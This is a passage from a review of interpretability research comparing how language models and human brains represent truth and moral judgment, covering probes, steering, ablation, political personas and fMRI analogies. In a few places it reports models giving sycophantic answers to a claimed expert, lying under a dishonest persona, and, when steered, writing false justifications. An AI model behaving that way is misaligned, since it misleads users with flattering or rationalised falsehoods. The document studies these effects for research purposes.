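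Researchers could test whether people's views about the nature of morality affect how they process moral claims. Before a scan, they would sort participants by whether they think morality is objective, then have both groups accept or reject the same moral and factual statements. If the difference in brain activity between accepting and rejecting moral statements were the same size in both groups, with a narrow margin of error, people's theories of morality would appear to make little difference to how they judge moral claims. The existing brain data can't show this, because the people who rated how fact-like the claims were weren't the people who were scanned.

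## Overlap between truth and moral evaluation inside language models

Researchers can run tests on language models that nobody has run on people. They can train a classifier on thousands of factual statements and try it on moral ones, or push a model's activations along a chosen direction and see how its answers change. In 2025 and 2026 several teams used these methods to study overlap between truth and goodness, or between different kinds of goodness. They worked mostly with models whose weights are public, because reading or changing a model's activations requires access to its weights.

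### Probes trained on facts and tested on ethics

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe trained on one kind of truth works on others. They collected positive and negative examples of five kinds: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level"), logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 examples of each kind except the ethical, for which the researchers took 4,000 short items from ETHICS, an existing collection of moral scenarios.

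They ran the examples through Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and trained a separate probe for each kind of example on the activations at one layer. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

Each probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on and worked well on the other four kinds. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. The human acceptance studies did not include this cross-decoding test.

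The same probes, trained on the five kinds, scored only about 0.55 on two tests of lying. In one, the model had answered a science or mathematics question and then switched to the answer preferred by a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so a general direction exists, even though training on one kind of example doesn't reliably find it.

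What the ethical result shows depends on how the researchers built the ethical items. Their main example, "I told the jury the correct information", describes an acceptable act and makes no moral claim. A probe that separates such acts from unacceptable ones separates good from bad, so the transfer may run from "true" to "good" and not from true facts to true moral claims. The paper's appendix, however, gives a format in which the user describes an act and the model replies with a verdict. Whether the verdict is true then depends on the act:

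| Act | "This is wrong." | "This is not wrong." |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the jury the truth | False | True |
| Lying to the jury | True | False |

If Ying and colleagues used all four combinations equally often, a probe for the goodness of the act would score at chance, because true and false verdicts would follow good acts equally often. Only a probe for the correctness of the verdict would succeed. If they used only the combinations in the right-hand column, every true verdict would follow a good act, and a probe for goodness would do as well as one for truth. They don't say which combinations they used, so their result is compatible with both readings.

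### General and specific truth directions

Ying and colleagues argue that a model can have both a general truth direction and specialized ones. To find the general directions, they trained a probe on all the datasets together, erased its direction from the activations, and repeated the process on what remained. The first direction alone classified every dataset with an accuracy between 0.85 and 1.00. After erasing the shared directions, they trained a new probe on each dataset. Each probe did well on its own dataset but performed near chance on the others.

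Between these extremes, some directions predict several kinds of truth but not all. When the researchers erased everything that predicted one kind, probes for the remaining kinds still worked on their own datasets but no longer transferred to some of the others. A mathematical model of these failures assigned most of the shared information to groups of three to six datasets. One group consisted of the ethical, definitional and logical examples, so ethics overlaps more with some kinds of truth than with others, at least in this model.

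The researchers also tested whether the model uses these directions. They switched to the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and gave it 1,024 factual questions, each with the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then steered the model by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations as it ran, and measured the change in log P(correct) − log P(wrong).

Steering along the specialized directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small. If the correct answer started out four times as likely as the wrong one, the specialized directions would make it about 4.2 times as likely, and the general direction would make it about 3.7 times as likely. The general direction raised the probability of both answers, but it raised the wrong answer's probability more.

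Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, since the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. They also suggest that the general direction may be only a sum of specialized directions, and that a probe can detect this sum but the model doesn't use it as such. They steered only factual questions, so nobody knows whether the general direction would change a moral verdict.

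### One axis for "good" and "true"

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, began with value judgments, asking Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They chose 134 statements that the model supported and opposed about equally often, then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the model's activations varied most. At layer 28, this direction accounted for 26 percent of the variation, and a statement's position along it correlated at 0.89 with the model's answer.

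Lu and colleagues then steered the model along this axis during other tasks. Steering one way made it rate news headlines more positively, and steering the other way made it rate them more negatively. When a prompt asked the model to choose between two words and gave no reason to prefer either, steering strongly affected its choice between words such as "correct" and "incorrect" but had no significant effect on its choice between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana".

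To compare the axis with truth, the researchers gave the model 100 statements about alphabetical order, such as "'a' comes before 'b'", and found the main direction of variation in the model's activations. The statements' positions along this direction and along the original axis correlated at 0.995. The researchers called the original axis the Valence-Assent Axis because it seemed to track both how good something is and whether the model agrees with a claim.

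The figure of 0.995 is easy to misread, because the two axes themselves correlated at only 0.64. Take two directions u and v, and let Σ be the covariance of the activations, which describes how they vary together. The correlation between the positions along u and v is

uᵀΣv ÷ √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

Ying and colleagues call the same quantity Mahalanobis cosine similarity, and found that it predicts how well a probe transfers much better than the ordinary cosine, which leaves out Σ (R² = 0.98 versus 0.56). It measures whether two directions sort a particular set of examples in the same way, and very different directions can do that. Suppose a model has only two activations, and that true statements fall near the point (5, 5) and false ones near (−5, −5), with a scatter of 0.5 on each activation. The two activations are at right angles, yet positions along them correlate at 0.99, because true statements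 are high on both and false ones are low on both. The result for alphabetical order therefore shows that the value axis separates the statements the model calls right from those it calls wrong, but not that the model has only one direction for both jobs. In the eight models Lu and colleagues tested, the correlation between the axes themselves ranged from 0.38 to 0.80.

The task's wording may also have increased the overlap. The model had to answer "right" or "wrong", which can express either a moral or a factual verdict, as can the "certo" and "errado" that Moll and colleagues used in their scanner study.

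### Assent or truth

The axis seems to follow what a model says more closely than what is true. Lu and colleagues used positions along it to predict each model's own answers about alphabetical order, and then to predict the correct answers. Smaller models often got these questions wrong, which made it possible to tell the two apart. The last two columns give AUROC scores:

| Model | Share of answers correct | Predicting the model's answers | Predicting the correct answers |
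|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 51% | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 69% | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78% | 0.94 | 1.00 |

In seven of the eight models, the axis predicted the model's own answers better than it predicted the truth. The exception was the largest, Qwen2.5 72B, where the axis predicted the truth almost perfectly even though the model answered about a fifth of the questions wrongly.

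Steering along the axis also changed factual answers. Lu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 14B 30 yes-or-no questions and had it write out its reasoning before answering. By their fitted slope, full steering against the truth cut the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 400. The written reasoning usually changed to match. The model defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet by writing that "i" comes before "h". On a question about toads and frogs, it stressed their differences when steered towards "no" and their shared classification when steered towards "yes".

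On debatable claims, such as "Aliens have visited Earth", the model's written stance moved from opposition to support as the push increased. At full strength, 67 percent of the model's arguments were still sound when it was pushed towards opposition, but only 37 percent when it was pushed towards support. Another language model graded the reasoning, and its grades agreed well with those of two human experts on a sample of 120 responses.

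A general push towards agreement could explain much of this, since it would make a model both support a policy and accept a falsehood. It explains the word-choice result less well, because nobody had asked the model to agree with anything. Lu and colleagues describe the axis as a signal for endorsing or rejecting a claim. They predict that it should have little effect when a model is only computing something, such as 3 + 8, but they didn't test this.

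### When one kind of good distorts another

Overlap between representations may or may not lead to mistakes. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models confuse moral goodness with good grammar or a high price. They wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer medication, and made four versions of each with increasingly bad grammar. In another set, they added an irrelevant object to each act, such as a watch costing $25 or $7,500.

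People kept morality and grammar apart. The researchers recruited 134 native English speakers, half to rate the morality of the sentences and half to rate the grammar, and the two sets of ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Many models did worse:

| Model | Grammar ratings: correlation with human moral ratings | Grammar ratings: correlation with human grammar ratings | Price ratings: correlation with human moral ratings | Price ratings: correlation with actual price |
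|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Qwen2.5 7B, for example, gave the sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a grammar score of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10. The sentence has no grammatical error.

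The distortion went only one way. The models' moral ratings hardly depended on grammar or price, and they correlated with human ratings at 0.91 or higher. The researchers also ruled out the explanation that the overlap arises because wicked acts and bad grammar are both rare in text. When they matched sentences for the probability the model assigned them, the moral and grammar ratings of Qwen2.5 7B still correlated at 0.40.

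The price result is harder to interpret because models rated the economic value of a whole sentence, and a sentence about a donated kidney may suggest something more valuable than the watch on a nurse's wrist. Cho and colleagues compared the ratings with retail prices and didn't collect human ratings of economic value, so people given the same instructions might have differed from retail prices in a similar way.

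The activations of several models showed the same overlap. Cho and colleagues found a moral direction by subtracting the average activation for bad acts from the average for good ones, and found directions for grammar and price in a similar way. In Qwen2.5 7B, the positions of sentences along the moral and grammar directions correlated at up to 0.75. In the same model, positions along the moral and price directions correlated at 0.37 at layer 9 and −0.80 at layer 17.

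The researchers then changed the moral direction to see whether it caused the errors. Ordinary ablation, which sets a sentence's position along the direction to zero, didn't give reliable results, so they subtracted twice as much, which turns a position of 3 into −3. This made Qwen2.5 7B worse at moral ratings and better at the other ratings. At the most effective layer, the correlation between its price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. Moral information had therefore been interfering with the other judgments.

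Model size did not predict entanglement, and the base versions of three models, before post-training, had the same overlap in their activations. Cho and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from the many uses of "good" in ordinary text. Large closed models didn't show the confusion in their ratings, although some smaller closed models did for price. None of these tests included factual truth.

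### The same attention heads for every norm

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, asked whether models have machinery of their own for moral judgment. They studied attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to the current one, in 14 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Their material consisted of pairs of short phrases that differ by a word or so, with one version better than the other:

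| Standard | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting a crying child at the playground | Mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Etiquette | Greeting a party's host on arrival | Avoiding a party's host on arrival |
| Evidence | Verifying a surprising statistic before citing it | Trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |

Other pairs concerned prudence and taste, and some described things for which nobody is responsible, such as a harvest. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 on which at least four agreed with the intended reading. Each phrase ended in "is morally" or just "is". The researchers measured the model's judgment as the probability it gave to 14 words such as "acceptable" and "good" minus the probability it gave to 14 others such as "wrong" and "bad".

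The researchers measured each head's effect by running the model on the worse phrase with that head's output copied in from the better one, then recording how far the judgment moved. A head's share is its effect divided by the total for all heads. They took the ten heads in each model that an earlier search on different pairs had identified as most moral, and compared their share on moral pairs with their share on pairs about other norms. If the ten heads had a share of 12 percent on both, the ratio of the two shares would be 1.

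Pooled over the 14 models, the ratio was 1.00 (97.5 percent interval 0.92 to 1.07) when the prompt included the word "morally", so the supposedly moral heads contributed about as much when the case involved a rude guest as when it involved a cruel bystander. Without the word, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96).

The models also needed these heads. Replacing the heads' output with its average removed this much of the preference for the better version, as the median over the models:

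| End of the prompt | Moral pairs | Pairs about other norms |
|---|---|---|
| "is morally" | 23% | 28% |
| "is" | 18% | 21% |

Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39 percent on 400 scenarios from ETHICS, the collection that Ying and colleagues also used. Removing ten random heads reduced it by 1 to 3 percent.

The heads also contribute to judgments that aren't about conduct. Their share was as large for pairs such as winning or losing a raffle, where something good or bad happens to a person but nobody has done anything right or wrong, at least when the prompt left out "morally". They mattered less when the model had to choose between two phrases labeled A and B. In that format, only about half of the models were damaged more by removing these heads than by removing any of the random sets of heads.

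The models still had information about which standard applied. When asked to complete "is a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the annotators' standard for 81 to 92 percent of the prompts. In seven of the eight models where the researchers removed the direction linked to moral words, the preference on moral pairs fell by 2 to 11 percent, while the preference on other pairs fell less or not at all. Moral verdicts therefore seem to have a small component that is specific to morality.

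Liga and colleagues did not test factual truth. Their pairs about evidence come closest, but trusting a surprising statistic is a careless act rather than a false statement. The heads might contribute just as much when a model judges whether Paris is the capital of France, or they might contribute nothing.

### Probes that shift with a political persona

The probes in these studies would be easier to interpret if a statement's position along a truth direction did not depend on the prompt. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) tested whether it does by asking models to respond as an American liberal Democrat or an American conservative Republican. They studied mainly Llama 3.1 8B and repeated the analysis on seven other models with up to 70 billion parameters.

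They collected 9,192 uncontroversial claims from Wikipedia articles, half true and half false, and 8,000 everyday acts, half acceptable and half not. They trained one set of probes on claims and another on acts, and held back 1,840 claims and 400 acts for testing. The model had no persona while they trained the probes. On new uncontroversial items, the truth probes were right 94 to 99 percent of the time and the morality probes about 99 percent. Accuracy stayed high when the model took on a political persona, except that one of the three types of truth probe fell from 97 to 88 percent under the conservative persona.

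Controversial items gave different results. The researchers wrote opposing pairs of factual claims on 12 topics, such as climate change and election fraud, and opposing acts on 30 topics, such as abortion and gun ownership. For claims that liberals tend to accept, one truth probe gave a median probability of "true" of 86 percent with no persona and 98 percent under the liberal persona. Under the conservative persona, the median fell well below 50 percent for all three types of truth probe. For acts that conservatives tend to approve of, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3 to 21 percent under the liberal persona and 67 to 97 percent under the conservative one, depending on the probe. The probes hadn't changed, so the persona must have moved the activations for these items across the probes' dividing line.

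The probe results mostly matched the model's answers. Even under the conservative persona, the answers rarely denied climate change, and the truth probes also classified many conservative claims as untrue. The persona also changed how other concepts were related. Under the liberal persona, words that fell towards "liberal" also tended to fall towards "good" (correlation 0.75). Under the conservative persona, words that fell towards "conservative" did (0.79). With no persona, there was almost no correlation (0.02).

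The labels for which claims liberals and conservatives would accept are a language model's guesses. Kozlowski and colleagues also trained the truth and morality probes separately and didn't test either kind on the other's data. The outputs of both kinds shifted with the persona, but this could happen whether or not truth and morality share a direction.

### Where the studies agree and where they clash

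All five teams found either something more general than a separate system for each kind of judgment or a representation that changes with context. Only Ying and colleagues and Lu and colleagues compared truth with moral or other value judgments directly, and their results differ. Steering along a general direction slightly worsened factual answers in Ying and colleagues' study but controlled them in Lu and colleagues' study. The difference may come from the tasks. Ying and colleagues measured which of two answers to an open question the model found likelier, so there was no claim to accept or reject. Lu and colleagues mostly asked for a verdict on a claim, where a signal for assent should matter most. They also chose steering strengths to cover the widest range over which the model's value judgments kept changing, while Ying and colleagues used one fixed strength in a different model.

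Whether a model's components appear specifically moral depends on which concepts serve as controls. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes for six types of moral concern, such as care and fairness, in three small models. In the main model, the probes' directions had an average cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for matched non-moral concepts, which looks like a shared moral component. But the controls weren't other norms, and Reblitz-Richardson notes that the shared part could reflect emotional weight in general. Liga and colleagues used other norms as controls, and the heads' apparent moral specialization disappeared. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, also used social norms as a control and found separable directions for five moral concerns in another set of 14 models.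 This is compatible with shared heads, because a model can represent what kind of wrong an act is in one place and produce the verdict with shared components.

The one-way distortion that Cho and colleagues found is harder to explain if models treat all norms alike. Moral content may produce a stronger signal in the machinery that all norms share. In Liga and colleagues' experiment, the models' median preference for the better version was 1.00 for moral pairs and 0.69 for other norms when the prompt ended in "morally". Without that word, the figures were 0.71 and 0.68, so a stronger moral signal might appear only when something in the prompt cues it. Nobody has tested this explanation on the grammar ratings.

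It is also unclear whether the general directions track truth or only what the model, or the character it is playing, would accept. The results of Lu and colleagues and of Kozlowski and colleagues suggest acceptance, but some trace of literal truth survives role-play. Ying and colleagues also trained a probe on statements made under the instruction to be dishonest, labeling the false statements as the honest ones. It scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of example, well below 0.5, which shows that it had partly learned the ordinary difference between true and false in reverse. The political personas likewise shifted contested facts and acts but left uncontroversial ones mostly in place.

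## How far the human findings help interpret overlap in models

If people judge that lying is wrong with the same brain processes they use to judge plain facts, a direction in a language model that tracks both moral and factual claims might also be a kind of belief. That inference depends on whether the methods used on brains and on models measure comparable things, and on whether the human findings are reliable enough to support it.

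### Matching the methods

Each main method for studying the brain has a counterpart for models:

| In people | In models | Where the analogy holds | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI contrast | Difference between mean activations | Both subtract one average from another, so both depend on the comparison condition | A voxel pools many neurons and a slow blood response, while researchers can read every activation exactly |
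| Pattern analysis | Probe | Both look for information spread over many units | A person gives a few hundred noisy trials, while a model can process thousands of statements |
| Cross-decoding | Probe transfer | Both test whether a rule learned on one kind of statement works on another | Researchers have tried facts to morals only in models |
| Brain damage | Ablation | Both test whether a judgment depends on a part | Injuries vary and can't be undone, while ablation is exact and reversible |

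A difference of means between a model's activations is nearly the same calculation as a contrast in brain imaging, but it has fewer sources of uncertainty. A model gives essentially the same activations every time it processes the same sentence, so the only real uncertainty comes from the choice of sentences. In a scanner, the same person's response to the same sentence also varies from one reading to the next.

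A finding that a brain region is "more active for morals than for facts" has no direct equivalent in a language model. Researchers usually take a higher fMRI signal to mean more neural activity, though this inference is not always safe. In a model, a unit with an activation of −3 is no less active than one with an activation of 3, so a difference in its activation shows only that it responds differently to morals and facts.

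Averaging across individuals also works differently in brains and models. Researchers align people's brains to a common template, then look for places that respond in most of them. The 512th activation in one model generally has no counterpart in another, so researchers have to analyze each model separately and compare the summaries. Fourteen models are also less informative than 14 people, because several may come from the same company and most learned from much the same text.

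Douglas and colleagues had about 180 trials per person to train and test their classifiers, and reduced each scan to a handful of components. Ying and colleagues had about 1,200 examples of most kinds of truth, and 8,192 activations per layer. Having that many activations also makes overfitting easier. A probe with 8,192 adjustable weights can almost always separate 180 examples perfectly, even if the labels "true" and "false" are assigned at random, so it has to be judged on new examples.

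Cross-decoding and probe transfer can disagree because researchers score them differently. Suppose accepted facts sit at 4 along some direction and rejected facts at 0, so a classifier trained on facts puts its dividing line at 2. Accepted morals sit at 9 and rejected morals at 5. The direction separates morals as well as it separates facts, but the classifier labels every moral statement accepted and is right half the time. Its AUROC on the moral statements would still be a perfect 1, because AUROC depends only on ranking. Douglas and colleagues reported accuracy, while Ying and colleagues mostly reported AUROC for transfer. A large difference in content between morals and facts could therefore make cross-decoding fail in people even if the two share an acceptance code. A human study should report both scores.

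Researchers have much more control over a model than over a brain. They can remove parts of a model and restore them, remove random parts for comparison, and examine the same model at different stages of training. Ying and colleagues trained probes on four ordinary kinds of truth and tested them on sycophantic answers. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the probes scored 0.74 before the training that turned it into a chat assistant and 0.62 afterward. A comparable human study would need to scan people before and after they learned to be agreeable.

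Ablation can also mislead, because setting a unit to zero can give later layers an input they never normally receive, and the resulting errors may come from that disruption. Researchers therefore need to show that removing the chosen units does more damage than removing others.

### Brain-scan localizers applied to models

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested whether a method for finding brain regions also finds the parts of a model that matter for these tasks. They applied the standard theory of mind localizer, which compares ten stories about false beliefs with ten about misleading photographs, to 11 language models and five models that also accept images. A second localizer compared hard and easy arithmetic.

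The researchers then set 1 percent of each model's units to zero, choosing the units the localizer ranked highest, those it ranked lowest, or random ones, and gave the model multiple-choice tests. Removing the highest-ranked units did not lower scores significantly more than removing the others. On a mathematics test, removing the lowest-ranked units lowered scores the most. For all three theory of mind tests, the units from the arithmetic localizer mattered more than those from the theory of mind localizer.

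The surprising effect of the lowest-ranked units may come partly from the sign problem. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the units with the lowest activation. If they included units with strongly negative activations, some of these supposedly idle units may have been responding strongly.

Localizers can work in models, at least for grammar. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that removing the 0.5 percent of units that responded most to grammatical agreement had an average effect of 5.34 percent on a grammar benchmark, compared with 0.97 percent for random units. With 5 percent of units removed, the figures were 15.17 and 12.72 percent, so the larger ablation nearly hid the difference between localized and random units.

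Tsvilodub and colleagues returned to theory of mind with far more material, asking whether models use the same units to work out what a character believes and to understand pragmatic meaning, such as irony. They used 1,400 stories and questions that GPT-5 had modeled on items from earlier fMRI experiments, and ranked units by the absolute size of the contrast. In 20 models, removing the theory of mind units worsened both abilities more than removing the least responsive units did.

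The extra damage was small, however. Removing the localized units lowered theory of mind performance by 0.25 on the log-odds scale of the researchers' statistical model, only 0.06 more than removing the control units did. For pragmatics, the figures were 0.30 and 0.07. Removing the control units therefore did about three-quarters as much damage in both cases. The researchers also couldn't show that removing the localized units harmed pragmatics more than general language ability, and removing them harmed the models' ability to keep track of objects in a story. The shared units may serve a more basic skill that all these tasks need.

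The study's localizer for moral intent is the most relevant to moral judgment. It compared stories that required a judgment about responsibility with closely paired stories that did not. The contrast was among the most reproducible in the study and held up in at least nine of ten splits of the data. Yet removing the units it identified did no more damage than removing the control units. A contrast can be reliable without identifying anything the model specially depends on, and the same could be true of a reliable contrast in the vmPFC.

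Tsvilodub and colleagues also tried the conjunction method that Theriault and colleagues had used on brain scans. For the false-belief stories, the units it selected overlapped by about half with those from a simple contrast, and removing either set had similar effects. Tsvilodub and colleagues warned that their results can't be translated directly into claims that models are organized like human brains, and nobody had used their new stories in a brain scanner.

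### Matching model activity to moral brain scans

A more direct approach is to compare a model's activations with brain activity for the same material. Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) tried this for moral judgment in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*. They also tried to make models more brain-like by training them on the brain scans.

The scans came from a public dataset, *Moral judgments of intentional and accidental moral violations* (Brown, Dungan and colleagues, 2016). The 39 participants read scenarios in four parts (background, action, outcome and intention) and rated how wrong each act was from 1 to 4. Karpov and colleagues used three families of older language models with 108 to 864 million parameters. They calculated a brain score for each model by fitting a regression that predicts brain activity from the model's activations, then correlating its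 predictions with activity left out of the fitting. A score of 1 would be a perfect match.

The extra training did not help. The largest model, DeBERTa, scored 0.271 before it and between 0.237 and 0.273 after various combinations of training on moral judgments and brain scans. Adding the scans didn't improve its moral judgments either. The models did no better in the regions of interest than in the vision regions chosen as a control, where the researchers expected no improvement. The researchers called the attempt unsuccessful and concluded that the field needs more data.

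This failure is weak evidence that models and brains process morality differently, since the models were small by current standards and the scans were few and noisy. A good match would have shown that model and brain respond to similar features of the stories, but it would have left the question of belief open. The scenarios varied in what someone did and whether they meant to, and participants rated wrongness rather than accepting or rejecting statements.

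The vision control is also open to question, because Lauer (2025) proposes that activity in visual cortex is enough to decode people's moral intuitions about images. This may not apply to Karpov and colleagues' participants, who read text, but it is a reason not to assume that visual areas carry no moral information.

*Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models*, a later comparison, had better results. It used representational similarity analysis, which compares the relations between items in two systems without matching individual voxels to units. For example, if theft and fraud produce similar patterns in the brain and both differ from the pattern for desecrating a grave, a researcher can check whether a model's activations group the three acts in the same way. The middle layers of several mid-sized models matched the posterior cingulate best, and their activity also predicted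 how wrong people thought the acts were.

According to the paper's abstract, this indicates a "shared computational substrate for moral evaluation", but the method cannot show that much. Two systems can agree on which items are similar while computing that similarity in different ways. In the human data, Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues (2017) found that patterns for harmful and impure acts converge in regions resembling the theory of mind network. A model could match the geometry there because it represents what the characters know and intend.

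Matches between models and brains are also common for ordinary language, so a match on moral material is not surprising in itself. *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* notes that researchers have consistently found significant correlations between brain activity and models of word meaning, but reports that models do poorly on the part of sentence meaning that depends on word order. This part is essential to moral judgment. "The guard threatened the prisoner" and "The prisoner threatened the guard" contain the same words, but a different person is to blame in each. A model could match brain activity well just by representing that both sentences are about threats.

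### Lessons that carry over from the brain studies

Brain research is most useful here for showing which mistakes to avoid. In human brain activity, accepting a moral claim can look like accepting a fact, while moral claims as a whole look more like preferences. So a report that truth and morality "overlap" in a model is incomplete unless it specifies the comparison. A probe trained to separate accepted from rejected facts could also separate accepted from rejected moral claims perfectly, even if a second probe tells facts from moral claims without error, because the two probes can use different directions.

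Overlap may also reflect evaluation in general. The clearest evidence comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks, such as a mathematics problem and a piece of fiction, and recorded which one each model chose to do. From these choices they calculated a score for how strongly the model preferred each task. They then trained a probe, without truth labels, to predict the scores from the model's activations.

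They next gave the probe 500 true and 500 false statements that both models could reliably tell apart. It separated them well, with an effect size of about 1.9 in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the probe could tell a random true statement from a random false one about 91 percent of the time in Gemma and 82 percent in Qwen.

A direction that predicts which tasks a model will choose therefore also carries information about truth. This is evidence against the idea that any overlap with truth must be a belief code. But in one version of the test, the prompt asked the model to say the statement, and in the other the statement appeared as the model's own answer. An assistant trained to be honest might prefer not to say false things, so the probe may have been detecting that preference. A researcher could check this by showing the model false statements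 that it has no reason to avoid, such as a character's mistake in a story that it only has to proofread.

Confidence is another rival explanation for the overlap in both brains and models, but the word means something different in each. The confidence signal that Lebreton and colleagues reported in the vmPFC is high for both a sure "yes" and a sure "no". Lu and colleagues suggest that their axis for "good" and "true" reflects a model's internal confidence, but that axis runs from firm rejection to firm acceptance. The second-largest source of variation in their model's activations is closer to human confidence, since it seemed to track how strong a judgment was in a preliminary analysis. If that holds up, acceptance and certainty are separable in the model, and researchers could test them separately, as Howlett and Paulus tried to do by grouping people's answers in two ways.

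A shared location is no better evidence of a shared representation in a model than in a brain. Pain and social rejection activate the same part of the cingulate in unrelated patterns, and the attention heads that Liga and colleagues studied may likewise handle different information on different occasions. A researcher who finds units shared by moral and factual judgments needs to show that a probe trained on one kind of judgment also works on the other, and that changing the shared direction changes both.

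### What the vmPFC's role does not explain

The vmPFC's ties to reward and emotion make it plausible that accepting a statement feels slightly rewarding to a person. The same inference doesn't apply to a language model, because nothing about its architecture makes a true statement pleasant.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small set of "value neurons" that encode value, and "dopamine neurons" that encode the difference between the reward a model expected and the reward it got. The value neurons also provide estimates of the model's confidence, much as value and confidence are hard to tell apart in the vmPFC. But the names come from an analogy between calculations in brains and models. Neurons can help predict whether an answer will earn a reward without having anything to do with enjoying it, and the paper's evidence doesn't concern moral statements. The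 resemblance is a reason to check whether these neurons overlap with a model's truth direction. An overlap would support the confidence explanation more than any explanation in terms of feeling.

The larger problem is that overlap in the human brain does not settle whether moral judgments are beliefs, because it fits non-cognitivism nearly as well as cognitivism. This makes the first premise the weakest in the argument that human overlap shows moral judgments to be beliefs, that models show similar overlap, and that models therefore have moral beliefs. Finding similar overlap in models does not resolve the ambiguity.

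### The same words in the training text

Agreement between people and models would also be weak evidence because the two are not independent. Models learn from text that people wrote, so if people talk about truth and goodness in similar ways, a model will tend to represent them similarly.

English makes this overlap especially likely because it uses the same words for factual and moral judgments. "Right" can mean correct or morally acceptable, "wrong" can mean false or immoral, and "good" can express approval of things as different as an argument, a person and a sandwich. A system that predicts the next word from the surrounding words would probably store these uses close together. Lu and colleagues think their axis probably arises as a model learns how human language links truth, value and agreement, and that later training may sharpen it.

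Studies of moral concepts in models support the idea that text shapes those concepts. Yu and colleagues found that models acquire a structure resembling human moral categories during pretraining, when they learn to predict text. Reblitz-Richardson looked for the division that moral foundations theory predicts between concerns about individuals (care and fairness) and concerns that bind groups (loyalty, authority and sanctity). The directions found by the probes showed no sign of this division and instead followed the statistics of the text. The test was too small to rule the division out, because five categories can be split into groups of two and three in only ten ways.

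A match between people and models adds little evidence that people have a shared belief code. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose models would show overlap between truth and morality with a probability of 90 percent if people have such a code, and 75 percent if they don't but use the same words for both. Finding the overlap would multiply the odds of a shared code by 0.9 ÷ 0.75, or 1.2, which raises a probability of 50 percent to about 55 percent.

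People may use "right" for both moral and factual judgments because the judgments really are alike, so the shared vocabulary could itself be evidence of similarity. This is a reasonable argument, but it relies on the language and doesn't require a model. A model adds to it only if it reveals a structure in the text that people hadn't noticed.

Researchers could test whether words with both moral and factual meanings cause the overlap by training two small models on the same text, except that in one copy an invented word would replace every moral use of "right", "wrong", "good" and "bad". If a probe trained on factual claims transferred to moral claims in the ordinary model but not in the altered one, the double meanings would explain the overlap. If it transferred equally well in both, the cause would have to be something subtler, such as similar patterns of argument around factual and moral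 claims. Researchers can't run this experiment on people because they can't control the language people grow up with so precisely.

### One experiment for people and models

The same set of statements could test people and models together. It would contain facts, morals and preferences, half of which mention someone's mind:

| | Mentions a mind | Doesn't mention a mind |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Many people feel lonely after moving to a new city | Lead pipes can contaminate drinking water |
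| Moral | It is wrong to mock a grieving colleague | It is wrong to dump used oil in a river |
| Preference | It is unpleasant to feel ignored at a party | Burnt toast tastes bad |

Most people would accept all six examples, which are about unpleasant things. Each would be paired with a statement that most people would reject, such as "It is fine to dump used oil in a river". There would be as many pleasant topics as unpleasant ones, with pairs such as "It is right to thank a volunteer" and "It is wrong to thank a volunteer". Accepted and rejected statements would then contain "wrong" equally often and be about equally pleasant topics.

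Each participant would judge ten topics for each combination of kind, verdict, pleasantness and mention of a mind, or 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 10 = 240 statements, fewer than the 300 in the 2008 study. They would see only one version of each topic. They would answer "agree" or "disagree", which avoids the double meaning of "right" and "wrong", and then rate how sure they were. The researchers would match accepted and rejected statements for certainty separately for each participant, because people are sure of different things, and for each model.

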